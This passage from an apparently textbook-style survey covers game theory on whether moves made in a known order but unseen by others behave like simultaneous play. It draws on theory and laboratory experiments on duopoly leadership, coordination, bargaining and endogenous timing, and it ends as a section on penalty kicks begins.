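Várdy also found a mixed equilibrium that preserves the leader's whole advantage when the cost of looking is small. Suppose looking costs 0.01 in Bagwell's example. The leader chooses the large output 99 per cent of the time and the moderate output otherwise. A follower who doesn't look makes the small output, which is a mistake 1 per cent of the time and then loses her 1. Looking therefore saves her 0.01 on average, exactly what it costs, so she is willing to look half the time. The leader gets 5 from the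 large output whether she looks or not. From the moderate output he gets 4 if she looks and 6 if she doesn't, which also averages 5. A similar equilibrium exists for any cost up to 0.5. Above that, looking is never worthwhile, because a follower can guess correctly at least half the time, and the only equilibrium is the simultaneous-play outcome.

This equilibrium depends on the leader having few options. If the leader can choose any quantity and the follower looks with some fixed probability, the leader's expected profit in a standard duopoly has a single peak. The leader then has one best quantity and no reason to randomise, so the follower can predict it and stops looking. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that a small cost of looking therefore gives both firms the payoffs they would get if the move were invisible. The result covers the usual models of competition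 in quantities, and in prices between firms with different products. In the earlier duopoly, charging the follower a penny to see firm 1's quantity would change the prediction from 60 for firm 1 and 30 for the follower to 40 each.

The leader's advantage also depends on what the follower can pay to see. Morgan and Várdy's *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* compares two kinds of rivalry for a prize. In their contests, the follower can pay to see how much effort the leader made but not how effective it was, and any price destroys the leader's advantage. In their tournaments, she can pay to see how effective the effort was but not the effort itself, and the leader keeps his whole advantage if the price is low enough. The results differ because a follower who knows the leader's strategy can work out his effort without looking, but she can't work out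 the luck that also affects how effective it was.

In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse lets the follower in a contest choose how accurate a signal of the leader's effort to buy. More accurate signals cost more, and she can't afford a perfect one. If the leader doesn't randomise, she buys no accuracy and the result is again the same as in simultaneous play. Suppose instead that the leader is the favourite and randomises between the effort he would make if she could see him and a slightly higher one. It is then worth her buying some accuracy. Because she expects more effort from him on average, she, as the underdog, makes less effort herself. Pelosse concludes that the leader does even better than he would if she could see him perfectly for free.

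Pelosse's result relies on the unusual assumption that inaccurate signals are drawn from the same probabilities that the leader uses to randomise. A firm's analyst or a litigant's investigator has no reason to make mistakes in proportions that match the other side's secret plans. Morgan and Várdy restore the advantage in a more general way. They replace full rationality with quantal-response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always. The leader's move is then never completely predictable, so observing it still has some value.

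In all of these models, the follower can disregard or decline information. If the move may leak instead, as in the earlier duopoly, the follower can't dismiss what she has seen, so a small chance that she misses the move doesn't eliminate the leader's advantage. In a two-quantity example by Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, play matches the simultaneous model if the follower sees the move at most two thirds of the time, and the sequential model if she sees it at least three quarters of the time. A leader should therefore prefer a channel that sometimes delivers nothing to one that sometimes delivers a false message.

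### Experiments with false signals

Bagwell's prediction is easy to test in a laboratory, because an experimenter can set the error rate exactly. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, recruited 120 economics undergraduates at Humboldt University in Berlin and divided them equally among three versions of the game, in which the signal was wrong 0, 1 or 10 per cent of the time. The students played five rounds in fixed roles and never met the same opponent twice.

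The money payoffs had the same structure as Bagwell's. The leader earned 4.80 marks if he chose large and the follower answered with small, and 3.20 if both chose moderate. In the versions with errors, leaders wrote their choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. Followers wrote their answer on the sealed envelope and opened it afterwards. Another 22 people later played the 10 per cent version for ten rounds.

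| Errors in the signal | Leaders choosing large, first round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

Leaders who faced errors learned to choose large, although Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that they will learn to choose moderate if there are any errors at all. The choices of leaders facing 1 per cent errors were even closer to the visible-leader outcome than those of leaders facing none. Huck and Müller put this down to boredom, because the game without errors was so simple that some leaders seemed to switch for the sake of a change. Only 3 of the 23 moderate choices in the version without errors followed a bad experience with the large one.

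Errors did matter to beginners. With 10 per cent errors, 21 of the 31 leaders chose moderate in the first round. In each of the last three rounds of the ten-round session, only two leaders chose moderate. They were the same two each time, and they told the experimenters that it seemed less risky. The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four levels of signal quality and likewise finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

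Huck and Müller interpret the late rounds as tentative support for van Damme and Hurkens. In the last round, the share of leaders who chose large was statistically compatible with the mixed equilibrium. The followers' choices fit it less well, as followers mostly believed the signal. With 10 per cent errors, followers in the equilibrium answer a "moderate" signal with the small output 37.5 per cent of the time, but in Huck and Müller's two sessions combined they did so in only 10 of 84 cases, or 12 per cent. After a "large" signal, followers in all the versions with errors chose the moderate output only 7.5 per cent of the time.

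Followers were right to trust the signal. When signals were wrong 1 per cent of the time, leaders chose moderate 17 per cent of the time, so a "moderate" signal was far more likely to be true than false. This also held when signals were wrong 10 per cent of the time, because leaders then chose moderate between 29 and 49 per cent of the time. Followers never became as sure of what leaders would choose as Bagwell's argument requires, and leaders learned that their choices affected what followers did.

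### Experiments with missing or costly information

In *Noisy leadership*, Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006) ran duopoly experiments in which followers saw the leader's output either exactly or not at all, and varied the probability of seeing it. Leaders gained more from moving first when this probability was higher, as the theory predicts, but less than predicted. Their 2002 working paper of the same title gives two reasons: leaders didn't push their advantage as far as they could, and followers who saw the leader's output tended to produce slightly more than their best reply.

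A follower who slightly overproduces can sharply reduce the leader's profit. In the earlier duopoly, if the follower responds to the leader's output of 60 by producing 33 instead of 30, her own profit falls from 900 to 891. The leader's profit falls from 1,800 to 1,620, barely more than the 1,600 he would earn in simultaneous play. The sequential model can therefore overstate the leader's advantage even when the follower sees his output perfectly.

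In 2004, Morgan and Várdy ran a Stackelberg game experiment in which followers could pay to see the leader's move. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that leaders kept their advantage when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive. This contradicts the prediction that any price, however low, would destroy the advantage. It fits the pattern of the signal experiments, in which small obstacles to observation had little effect on practised players and large ones pushed them towards simultaneous play.

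### Where the simultaneous model takes over

The laboratory results suggest replacing Bagwell's sharp break with a gradual one. If followers believe what they see, a leader with two options should commit when

*b* × (1 − 2*w*) > *c*,

where *b* is what he gains when the follower gives the reply he wants and *c* is what he gives up by committing. In Bagwell's example *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so the limit is an error rate of 25 per cent. If *c* were 1.8, the limit would be 5 per cent. No single level of accuracy therefore separates the two models. A small advantage to moving first disappears after a few errors, while a large one survives many.

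When observation is costly, whether the follower looks depends on the cost and on how unsure she is about the leader's move. In Bagwell's example, a follower who thinks there is a 17 per cent chance that the leader chose moderate should accept a cost of up to 0.17 to find out. If looking costs more, she won't do it, and the leader gains nothing by committing.

Huck and Müller's results support the sequential model for practised players when no more than 10 per cent of signals are wrong. They don't settle what happens between 10 and 25 per cent. They also give the simultaneous model some support for people who play once and know that the signal is often wrong, since about two thirds of the leaders in that position chose as the model predicts. But those leaders were economics students choosing between two outputs, and Huck and Müller expect that with more outputs to choose from, play might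 fall somewhere between the two models.

Pairs are also the easiest case. In a fully sequential game with ten players, the tenth has to see nine earlier moves. If she misreads each one independently 1 per cent of the time, she gets them all right in 91 per cent of games. If she misreads each one 10 per cent of the time, she gets them all right in only 39 per cent. With the accuracy that preserved the leader's advantage in Berlin, the tenth player would be wrong about at least one earlier move in most games.

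## Experiments on players who know the order but not the moves

Kreps counted his students' choices informally, and experimenters have since made the comparison under controlled conditions. They give players two versions of a game with the same options, payoffs and information, but in one they also announce who chooses first. If a hidden sequence is equivalent to simultaneous play, the announcement should not change what players choose.

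### First movers and their favourite outcomes

*Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1993) reports one of the most influential of these experiments, though it was testing a different idea. One player could take a fixed payment or play the battle of the sexes instead. Suppose Ann could take a sure 3. If she turns it down, Ben can infer that she is going to the concert, because she could get 4 there but only 2 at the football. He could infer nothing from her turning down a sure 1, since she could get more than that at either place.

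Sadanand and Tsakas recount that when one player went first, unseen by the other, the two usually reached the first player's favourite equilibrium, whether the payment was informative, uninformative or missing. Capra and colleagues report that when players chose simultaneously, play settled into the mixed equilibrium. In that equilibrium, Ann and Ben, with their payoffs, would meet on only four evenings in nine.

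This shows that the order can matter, but not whether players acted as if they could see the first move or just used the order as a tie-breaker. An experiment published by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller in 2005 suggests that a weak cue is enough to influence play. In one version, a player first chose which of two coordination games to play, and the choice didn't affect anyone's money. Capra and colleagues report that players were still significantly more likely to coordinate on the outcome that player preferred, whichever game it was.

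Werner Güth, Steffen Huck and Amnon Rapoport (1998) also found that the order influenced play in the battle of the sexes, but not in games that players could solve by eliminating dominated options. In one experiment the first player could send a message. Hammond, whose theory relies on messages that players imagine but never send, criticises the instructions for telling participants that the second player "learns about" the first player's decision. This wording gave them little reason to suspect that a message might be false.

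*Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* (Rapoport, 1997) uses the battle of the sexes only as an opening example. Rapoport expected critics to object that the effect of the order in two-player games is too obvious to be informative about larger groups, so all three of his experiments had at least three players. In the simplest, 36 students at Baylor University played a coordination game in groups of three, earning money only if all three chose the same option.

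| All three choose | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $10 | $6 | $2 |
| b | $2 | $10 | $6 |
| c | $6 | $2 | $10 |

In 20 of the 60 rounds, the students knew the order of play but could not see earlier choices. If they had ignored the order, they would have chosen the first mover's favourite about a third of the time. They chose it 63 per cent of the time (66 per cent when they moved first, 63 per cent when second and 59 per cent when third). The later movers' choices are stronger evidence that the order mattered, because choosing the first mover's favourite meant giving up their own.

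Rapoport reshuffled the groups and the players' numbers after every round, so nobody could build a reputation as a leader. The share choosing the first mover's favourite was also steady over time, at 61 per cent in the first ten of these rounds and 64 per cent in the last ten. Fourteen students followed the order in at least 17 of the 20 rounds, but others ignored it and some always chose the same option. At the overall rates, all three members of a group would choose the first mover's favourite only about a quarter of the time.

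### Sharing a pool and paying for a public good

In another of Rapoport's experiments, 45 students at the University of Haifa played in groups of five. Each player requested units from a common pool. If the requests totalled no more than the pool contained, everyone got what they had asked for. Otherwise, nobody got anything. In one version, the pool was equally likely to be any size from 0 to 1,000.

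A player who asks for *r* when the group's total is *R* gets it with probability (1,000 − *R*)/1,000, so her expected payoff is *r* × (1,000 − *R*)/1,000. This is the duopoly problem with five firms instead of two. In simultaneous play, each player should ask for 1,000/6, or about 167. In the only other equilibria, the players ask for so much that nobody can get anything. If players see earlier requests, each should, by backward induction, ask for half of what is left. The table compares these predictions with the average requests in the hidden sequence and in an earlier experiment by Rapoport and others, where students from the same university could see earlier requests.

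| Position | Simultaneous prediction | Hidden sequence, observed | Visible sequence, observed | Visible sequence, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 167 | 182 | 205 | 500 |
| Second | 167 | 164 | 170 | 250 |
| Third | 167 | 154 | 150 | 125 |
| Fourth | 167 | 117 | 115 | 63 |
| Fifth | 167 | 121 | 125 | 31 |

Requests fell with position nearly as much in the hidden sequence as in the visible one. This game has only one reasonable equilibrium, so the students can't have been using the order to choose between equilibria. In another version, they knew that the pool contained exactly 500 units. Any set of requests adding up to 500 was then an equilibrium, so the order could have helped them choose one. Yet average requests in the hidden sequence fell only from 95 in first position to 85 in fifth, which was not statistically significant, compared with a fall from 157 to 71 in the visible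 sequence.

Rapoport also asked the students to guess the others' requests. They expected players early in the line to have asked for more, much as those players actually had. Their guesses about people who had yet to choose did not vary with position. He concluded that the students thought about what had already happened and did not reason backwards from the end.

In Rapoport's remaining experiment, seventy students at the Technion in Israel played a public good game in groups of seven. Each could keep 6 shekels or contribute them, and if at least four people contributed, everyone received 12. If players can see earlier choices, the first three should keep their money, because the last four will then have to contribute. In the hidden sequence, Rapoport gave nobody the fourth position. Students contributed 19 per cent of the time in the first three positions and 39 per cent of the time in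 the last three.

Each student played two pairs of consecutive games and moved from one end of the line to the other within each pair. Students made the same choice in both games in 92 of the 140 pairs, changed it in the predicted direction in 39, and changed it the other way in nine. The effect was significant only in the second game of each pair. Students may not have paid attention to their position until it changed, in which case the design produced part of the effect. These students were the largest group in these experiments, and most of them ignored the order.

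### The weak link and Li's challenge

In Weber and colleagues' weak-link game, where everyone has the same favourite equilibrium, three players each choose an effort from 1 to 7. In the payoffs that Li gives, a player earns

0.6 + 0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort).

Everyone earns 1.30 if all three choose 7, and 0.70 if all three choose 1. A player who chooses 7 while another chooses 1 earns only 0.10. Any outcome in which all three choose the same effort is an equilibrium. If players could see earlier choices, the first would choose 7 and the others would match it.

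Average effort was about one level higher when the players chose in a known order, without seeing each other's choices, than when they chose simultaneously. Weber and colleagues describe this effect as real but not substantial. They kept the same three people together for several rounds, always in the same order, and told them after each round what everyone had chosen. Li attributes the effect to this repetition with feedback, not to the order of moves within a round. A first mover who chooses a high effort in round one probably loses money, but the other two then see that she is willing to lead and may follow her in round two.

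Li tested the idea with students at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. With fixed groups of three, Li replicated the earlier result, with average effort again about one level higher in the hidden sequence. Li then ran the hidden sequence with groups that changed at random after every round, so that the first mover no longer stayed the same. Average effort started at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2 in the last three of the ten rounds. The lowest effort in a group was above 1 in only two of 30 cases.

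This is strong evidence that players don't simply act as if they could see the first mover's choice, because they would then choose 7. It is much weaker evidence that the order has no effect at all. Only nine people took part, in a single session, and one low effort can quickly discourage everybody in such a small pool. Li also reports no weak-link game in which groups changed and players chose simultaneously. Effort might have started lower or fallen faster in such a game, and a difference of one level could easily have gone unnoticed.

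A second test used pairs, with new partners after each round. Both players earned 0.90 if they both took the risky option and 0.30 if they both took the safe one. If they chose differently, the player who took the safe option got 0.60 and the other got nothing. The 42 participants chose the safe option 79 per cent of the time in the hidden sequence and 77 per cent of the time in simultaneous play. But the rate in simultaneous play was 59 per cent in one session and 92 per cent in the other. The experiment had only two sessions of each kind, so it could not have detected a moderate effect.

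In another treatment, Li kept the groups fixed and labelled the players first, second and last, although they all chose simultaneously. Effort rose by as much as it had in the hidden sequence, so the passage of time didn't matter. Without the labels, players who choose simultaneously in fixed groups also learn everyone's past choices, but they don't reach the same effort. The labels probably helped players know whose example to follow, so signalling between rounds and the use of order as a cue may have worked together.

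Li's criticism does not apply to Rapoport's coordination game, where groups changed every round and the effect lasted. Players in that game disagree about which equilibrium is best, so any rule for choosing one helps them. In the weak-link game they already agree, but choosing 7 is risky, and knowing who went first does not make it safer.

### Bargaining, trust and Selten's Horse

Weber and colleagues also varied the order in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split a sum of money, and a responder states the smallest offer he will accept without seeing the proposer's offer. If the first mover's choice were visible, she would get almost everything, as proposer by offering next to nothing or as responder by demanding nearly the whole sum. Any split in which the offer equals the smallest acceptable amount is an equilibrium of the hidden game, so virtual observability predicts that the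 order will matter a lot. According to Capra and colleagues, proposers offered almost the same amounts whether they went first, went second or moved at the same time as the responders, and responders changed their demands only a little. Weber and colleagues think the order had little effect because players strongly preferred fair splits.

Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, studied a related question with 254 participants in Copenhagen. Player A demands a share of 100 points, then player B does, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. B can choose whether to see A's demand before making their own. If A knows that B won't look, A can't safely ask for more than half, so B gains by publicly refusing to look.

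The test of the order effect compared two versions in which A never found out whether B would look. B decided before A made a demand in one version and afterwards in the other. In theory, B should look in both.

| When B decides whether to look | Share of B players who look | A's average demand |
|---|---|---|
| Before A's demand, and A knows the decision | 29.3% | 49.6 if B refuses, 63.3 if B looks |
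| Before A's demand, unknown to A | 81.8% | 59.9 |
| After A's demand | 88.8% | 59.5 |

The gap between 81.8 and 88.8 per cent might mean that some B players felt they had committed themselves even though A couldn't know it. The gap was gone from the ninth of the 15 rounds onwards. A's demands were nearly identical throughout. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, reanalysed the data, allowing for repeated choices by the same people, and found only weak signs of an order effect in the early rounds. By contrast, whether A knew about B's decision made a difference of more than 50 percentage points.

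In an earlier experiment by Poulsen and Jonathan Tan, the responder set the smallest offer they would accept, and the proposer chose whether to look at it before making an offer. The responder could not see whether the proposer looked. A proposer who only wants money should look and accept whatever the responder demands, so the responder should demand nearly everything. Many proposers refused to look and offered half. Responders asked for more when proposers could look, but the increase was much smaller than the theory predicts.

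Capra and colleagues used a trust game in which an investor with 4 dollars sends some of it to a trustee, and the experimenters triple the amount. The trustee decides how much to send back before learning what the investor sent. If she returns less than twice what the investor sent, both get 2 dollars instead. Their theory of General Virtual Observability, in which the first mover wrongly believes that the second will see her move, predicts that an investor who goes first will send everything and a trustee who goes first will return nothing. Investors sent 1.94 on average when they went first and 1.98 when they went second. Trustees returned 5.37 when they went first and 5.52 when they went second. With 54 investors in each version, the data rule out an effect close to the predicted four dollars, but not one of about half a dollar.

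Sadanand and Tsakas ran Selten's Horse with 96 participants at the University of Cyprus, who played 50 rounds in changing groups and roles. Virtual observability predicts the better equilibrium, with payoffs of 3, 3 and 2, when player 3 moves last, and payoffs of 1 each when he moves first in secret. Participants made the choices that lead to the better outcome in 31 per cent of rounds when player 3 moved last and 32 per cent when he moved first. The theory also predicts that player 3 will switch to the cautious option, right, when he moves first, but he chose it 31 per cent of the time when he moved first and 36 per cent when he moved last.

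They also estimated how likely players thought it was that the next player in line could see their hidden moves. The best estimates were 11 per cent with the original order and 18 per cent with player 3 first, but both ranges of plausible values begin at zero. Players gave no weight to being seen by anyone further along. The game is harder to understand than the battle of the sexes, so players' mistakes could have hidden a small effect. Still, the theory's main prediction failed in a test run by one of its originators.

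### First movers who think harder

Capra and colleagues describe a hide-and-seek game that Stefan Penczynski (2016) studied. One side picks a hiding place and the other tries to guess it. The only equilibrium is mixed, so virtual observability with its final check predicts that order has no effect. Penczynski had participants play in teams of two, and each member sent the other a suggested decision with reasons. The messages showed more steps of reasoning when the sides moved in a known order without seeing earlier moves than when they moved simultaneously.

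Capra and colleagues found something similar with 108 participants at the Claremont Colleges. Each person played four games once and learned no results until the end, so players could not use earlier rounds to send signals. Two of the games were versions of the Traveler's Dilemma. In one, both players moved simultaneously, and in the other, the second player moved without seeing the first player's claim. Their theory predicted that first movers would claim the maximum of 8 because they would expect the other traveller to undercut them anyway.

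| | Average claim | Share claiming 4, the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| First movers | 5.57 | 37% |
| Simultaneous play | 5.94 | 26% |
| Second movers | 6.14 | 15% |

First movers claimed less than second movers, the reverse of the prediction. Capra and colleagues suggest that going first makes people examine the game more carefully and follow the undercutting argument further. Claiming less did not necessarily earn them more, since a traveller who claims 4 can get at most 5, while two who both claim 6 get 6 each.

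The evidence for a difference between first and second movers is fairly strong, but the evidence for a difference from simultaneous play is weaker. First movers claimed 0.27 less on average in the hidden sequence than the same people did in simultaneous play. Capra and colleagues report a p-value of 0.041 for this, from a one-sided test. Their theory predicted a change in the other direction, so a two-sided test is more appropriate, and it would give about 0.08. The difference between 37 and 26 per cent is similarly borderline. A larger experiment is needed to show whether first movers become more careful, second movers less careful, or both.

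### Four explanations compared

The researchers offer four main explanations for these results. One is that players use the order as a cue for choosing among equilibria. Another, from Li, is that first movers signal to the group from one round to the next. A third, from Penczynski and from Capra and colleagues, is that a known order can make people reason more carefully. The fourth is an illusion of control, in which a first mover acts as if her hidden choice could influence the next player's.

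| Result | Cue for choosing an equilibrium | Signalling between rounds | Closer thinking | Illusion of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mover's favourite common among changing partners | Explains | Does not | Does not | Partly |
| More effort in fixed weak-link groups | Only if it shows whom to follow | Explains | Does not | Explains |
| Early players ask for more from an uncertain pool | Does not | Does not | Does not | Partly |
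| Low claims by first movers in the Traveler's Dilemma | Does not | Does not | Explains | Predicts the reverse |
| No effect in the trust game | Explains | Explains | Only if fairness hides it | Only if fairness hides it |

The cue explanation is the best account of the large, lasting effects. Rapoport's later movers gave up their own favourites round after round because they expected the others to do the same. It also explains why an irrelevant first choice was enough to produce an effect in Huck and Müller's experiment. It doesn't apply when there is only one equilibrium, so it can't explain the requests from an uncertain pool or the low claims in the Traveler's Dilemma.

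Rapoport thought that the pool results might be more damaging to standard theory. His students asked for less when they were further back in the order, and seem to have believed, perhaps from experience of real queues, that people at the front take more. Nash equilibrium requires such expectations about others to be correct. The students' expectations about earlier players were roughly correct, but their requests weren't best replies. If the first four ask for 182, 164, 154 and 117, the fifth should ask for (1,000 − 617)/2, or about 192, instead of 121.

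An illusion of control could explain a first mover's boldness, but it concerns her beliefs about later players. Rapoport's students didn't adjust their guesses about later players to their own position. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the first mover should claim 8 whether she believes the second mover will undercut her or, as in a 2017 model by Brendan Daley and Philipp Sadowski, copy her.

There is better evidence that people feel differently about guessing something that has already happened. Colin Camerer and Risto Karjalainen (1994) studied a version of matching pennies in which the second player could not see the first player's move. Players who wanted the coins to differ preferred to choose heads or tails themselves when they moved first, but to leave the choice to a random device when they moved second. Order seems to affect how people deal with uncertainty even when they don't have to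 choose between equilibria.

Susanne Abele and colleagues proposed in 2004 that simultaneous choices make people think of games of luck, while sequential choices make them think about the other person. This would explain why players reason more carefully when they know the order of play. In a 2005 study of public goods, Abele and Karl-Martin Ehrhart suggested that choosing simultaneously makes people feel more like a group and so more willing to cooperate. Experiments gave both ideas some support, but Capra and colleagues note that neither makes clear predictions outside coordination games.

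Repeated play helps to distinguish the explanations further. The order effect stayed constant over Rapoport's coordination rounds, where following the first mover benefits a player as long as enough others do it too. It disappeared within nine rounds of Poulsen's bargaining game, where a player gains nothing by secretly refusing to look. People seem to keep using the order of unseen moves when it helps them to coordinate, and to learn to ignore it when it doesn't.

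## Choosing the model for a real situation

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what each player can see, but elsewhere the modeller has to find out. The standard view is hard to apply because, in most real situations, at least one player knows something about what another has done. *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021), for example, calls a game sequential even if only some players can see some of the others' actions before choosing. Five questions help the modeller decide whether players see little enough of each other's actions to justify a simultaneous model.

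1. Can an actor see the others' choices before committing to her own? It isn't enough that the choices become public eventually. The news has to reach her while she can still act on it.
2. Are earlier choices irreversible? In the duopoly, firm 2 cuts its output to 30 only because firm 1 is stuck with 60. If firm 1 could quietly change its quantity later, showing firm 2 a plan to make 60 would commit it to nothing.
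3. Can a choice stay hidden, or might it leak? A leak brings the game closer to the sequential model, but how much closer depends on how accurate it is and on what the first mover stands to gain.
4. Is there a deadline? If everyone can revise until a fixed moment and nobody can react afterwards, the choices that count are simultaneous, whatever people showed each other earlier.
5. Can the actors choose when to move? If they can, the order of play is something the model should predict, not something the modeller can assume.

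An organiser can settle these questions by using sealed bids. The bids stay closed until a deadline, and nobody can change a bid or react to another one. Suppose two firms bid for a licence, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each firm knows only what the licence is worth to it, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, each firm bids half that amount, and the seller gets 33.3 on average.

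Now suppose a clerk shows the first firm's bid to the second, which can win by matching it. The first firm's best bid is still half its value, even if it knows about the leak. But the second firm never pays more than the first firm's bid, so the seller's average revenue falls to 25. The first firm's chance of winning falls from one half to one quarter, so a firm that suspects the clerk will hand in its envelope at the last minute. This restores simultaneous play without any help from the organiser.

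### When the players choose the order

In 1990 Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky proposed two ways to model the choice of when to move. In the first, the game with observable delay, each firm announces whether it will produce early or late, sees the other's announcement, and must then produce when it said it would. The announcements themselves form a game, whose payoffs are the profits from the earlier duopoly.

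| | Firm 2: early | Firm 2: late |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: early** | 1,600, 1,600 | 1,800, 900 |
| **Firm 1: late** | 900, 1,800 | 1,600, 1,600 |

Each firm earns more by announcing "early", whatever the other announces. So both produce early and make 40 each. The simultaneous model is the right one here because neither firm wants to be the follower, even though either could have waited to see the other's output.

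McAdams's *Endogenous Timing of Moves in 2x2 Games* applies the same method to games with two players and two actions each. If no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, there are 78 strategically distinct games of this kind, and 60 of them have a single Nash equilibrium. In all 60, the early-or-late game leads to the same single outcome whether the players commit to their times simultaneously or one after the other.

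In matching pennies, both players want to go last, so both choose "late" and play is again simultaneous. In the prisoner's dilemma where Ben likes to repay cooperation, both do better if Ann goes first and Ben sees her choice, so she moves early, he moves late, and they cooperate. The battle of the sexes has three equilibria, so McAdams's theorem doesn't cover it. Ann and Ben both prefer a visible order to simultaneous play with randomising, but each wants to go first, so they disagree about timing just as they disagreed about the concert and the football.

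McAdams also gives an example in which one player blocks the other's plan. The US Department of Energy and DARPA, the US defence research agency, each fund either battery or solar research. The numbers rank the outcomes, with 4 the best.

| | DARPA: batteries | DARPA: solar |
|---|---|---|
| **Energy: batteries** | 2, 4 | 4, 3 |
| **Energy: solar** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

The Department of Energy does better with batteries whatever DARPA does, so if they choose simultaneously, both fund batteries and the department gets its second-worst outcome. If the department could commit first and DARPA could see its choice, it would choose solar, DARPA would follow, and the department would get a payoff of 3. The department can try to go first by asking Congress for its money this year, but DARPA can ask this year too, which makes the choices simultaneous.

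This works only if DARPA can commit in advance to acting this year. Without such a commitment, there is also an equilibrium in which the department funds solar at once, expecting DARPA to wait and follow. A modeller therefore needs to know whether actors publicly commit in advance to when they will act, or act when they are ready.

Hamilton and Slutsky's second model covers actors who can go first only by acting. *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) describes this game with action commitment. Each firm either chooses its quantity in the first period, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same, or waits and sees what the rival did. The game has three equilibria without randomising. In two of them, one firm leads and the other follows. In the third, both firms produce the simultaneous quantities in the first period, but this is a weakly dominated strategy because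 waiting would never have been worse and might have been better. Most theorists therefore expected a leader and a follower to emerge.

This conclusion does not extend to larger groups. Huck and colleagues report that Toshihiro Matsumura showed in 1998 that with *n* firms, at least *n* − 1 choose the first period. With ten firms, at least nine produce without seeing what the others in that period produce. Only with two firms is there an equilibrium in which every firm moves in a different period, so letting many firms choose when to move gives little support to a fully sequential model.

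In laboratory experiments, players only partly follow the theory, whether the game has observable delay or action commitment. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, tested the game with observable delay on students who met a new partner in each of 30 rounds. Theory predicts that every player will choose "early", but the share who did rose only from 57 per cent in the first ten rounds to 72 per cent in the last ten. In the last ten rounds, both firms moved early in 55 per cent of markets, one led in 35 per cent, and both waited in 10 per cent. Huck and colleagues used the same demand and costs in the game with action commitment, where theory predicts a leader and a follower. Their students moved early at a similar rate, 61 per cent overall, and chose the leader's predicted quantity in only 53 of 543 early moves.

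Followers seem to have caused both failures, because they produced more than their best reply when a leader tried to exploit going first. In the last ten rounds of the game with observable delay, leaders earned 48.7 on average, less than the 56.2 that firms earned when both moved early. A firm that expected its rival to move late therefore had no strong reason to move early. Fonseca and colleagues add that some people may like to put off decisions even when they gain nothing by it.

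### Games that cannot be run on a clock

A modeller can also write down a tree that people could not play as drawn. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2018) gives an example in which a coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn then bets on whether she was first, and wins 1 if she is right. The tree puts each player's "I am first" and "I am second" in the same information set, so each player should win half the time.

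If the organiser tosses the coin at noon, then asks one player at 12.01 and the other at 12.02, anyone with a watch can tell whether they are first or second and wins every time. No other schedule solves this problem, because to hide the order the organiser would have to ask each player at a fixed time, regardless of who goes first. Ann's fixed time would have to be earlier than Ben's when she goes first and later when he does, which is impossible.

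Jakobsen and colleagues call a game exactly timeable if an organiser can give every decision point a time so that each move comes at least one unit after the move before it and all points in the same information set have the same time. In their test, each information set is a dot, and an arrow runs from one dot to another wherever a move at the second can directly follow a move at the first. The game is exactly timeable if the arrows never form a loop. In the betting game, one arrow runs from Ann to Ben and another from Ben to Ann, so the arrows form a loop. If Ann played only when the coin came up heads, and then always went first, no arrow would lead back to her, and the organiser could always ask her at 12.01 and Ben at 12.02.

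The organiser can hide the order approximately with random delays. Suppose she picks a random minute from 1 to 100, asks the first player then, and asks the second player a minute later. A player asked in minute 1 knows she is first, and a player asked in minute 101 knows she is second, but a player asked at any other time learns nothing about the order. Each player then wins 50.5 per cent of the time instead of 50, but the game can take up to 101 minutes.

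Other games take far longer. Suppose three players secretly get the numbers 1, 2 and 3 at random, and nobody may learn her own number. The turns go in the order 2, 3, 3, 1, 1, 2. Player 2 takes the first and last turns, so the gap between her turns is longer than the other two players' gaps put together. She can therefore infer her number from the length of her gap unless the gaps vary enormously from one run to the next. Jakobsen and colleagues measure the leak by ε, the largest difference that a player's number makes to the probability of any set of times she might observe. They prove that some runs of this game must last at least 2^(1/(2ε)) time units. The table converts this bound to real time, assuming turns can be one second apart.

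| Permitted leak, ε | Length that some runs must reach |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 seconds |
| 0.05 | 17 minutes |
| 0.02 | 388 days |
| 0.01 | 36 million years |

With more players, the required time can grow as a tower of powers (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). Every finite game is approximately timeable in principle, but Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that some are untimeable in practice. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) uses a version of timeability as a regularity condition on the games it studies.

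Knowing the time matters most in models that assume people don't know their place in a queue. A depositor who tries to withdraw her money a minute after the bank opens knows she is near the front. An experimenter can avoid this problem by running the game simultaneously, collecting all the decisions at once and drawing the order afterwards. That isn't possible when a later player's turn depends on what an earlier player did. If Ben gets to bet only when Ann has guessed correctly, the experimenter can't collect both decisions together without changing the game.

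### Penalty kicks

Field data can sometimes show whether people respond to each other's moves. Penalty kicks in football are the standard example, because the players have few choices, the stakes are high and the result is immediate. The kicker usually scores if the goalkeeper goes to a different corner, so each wants to be unpredictable, as in matching pennies.

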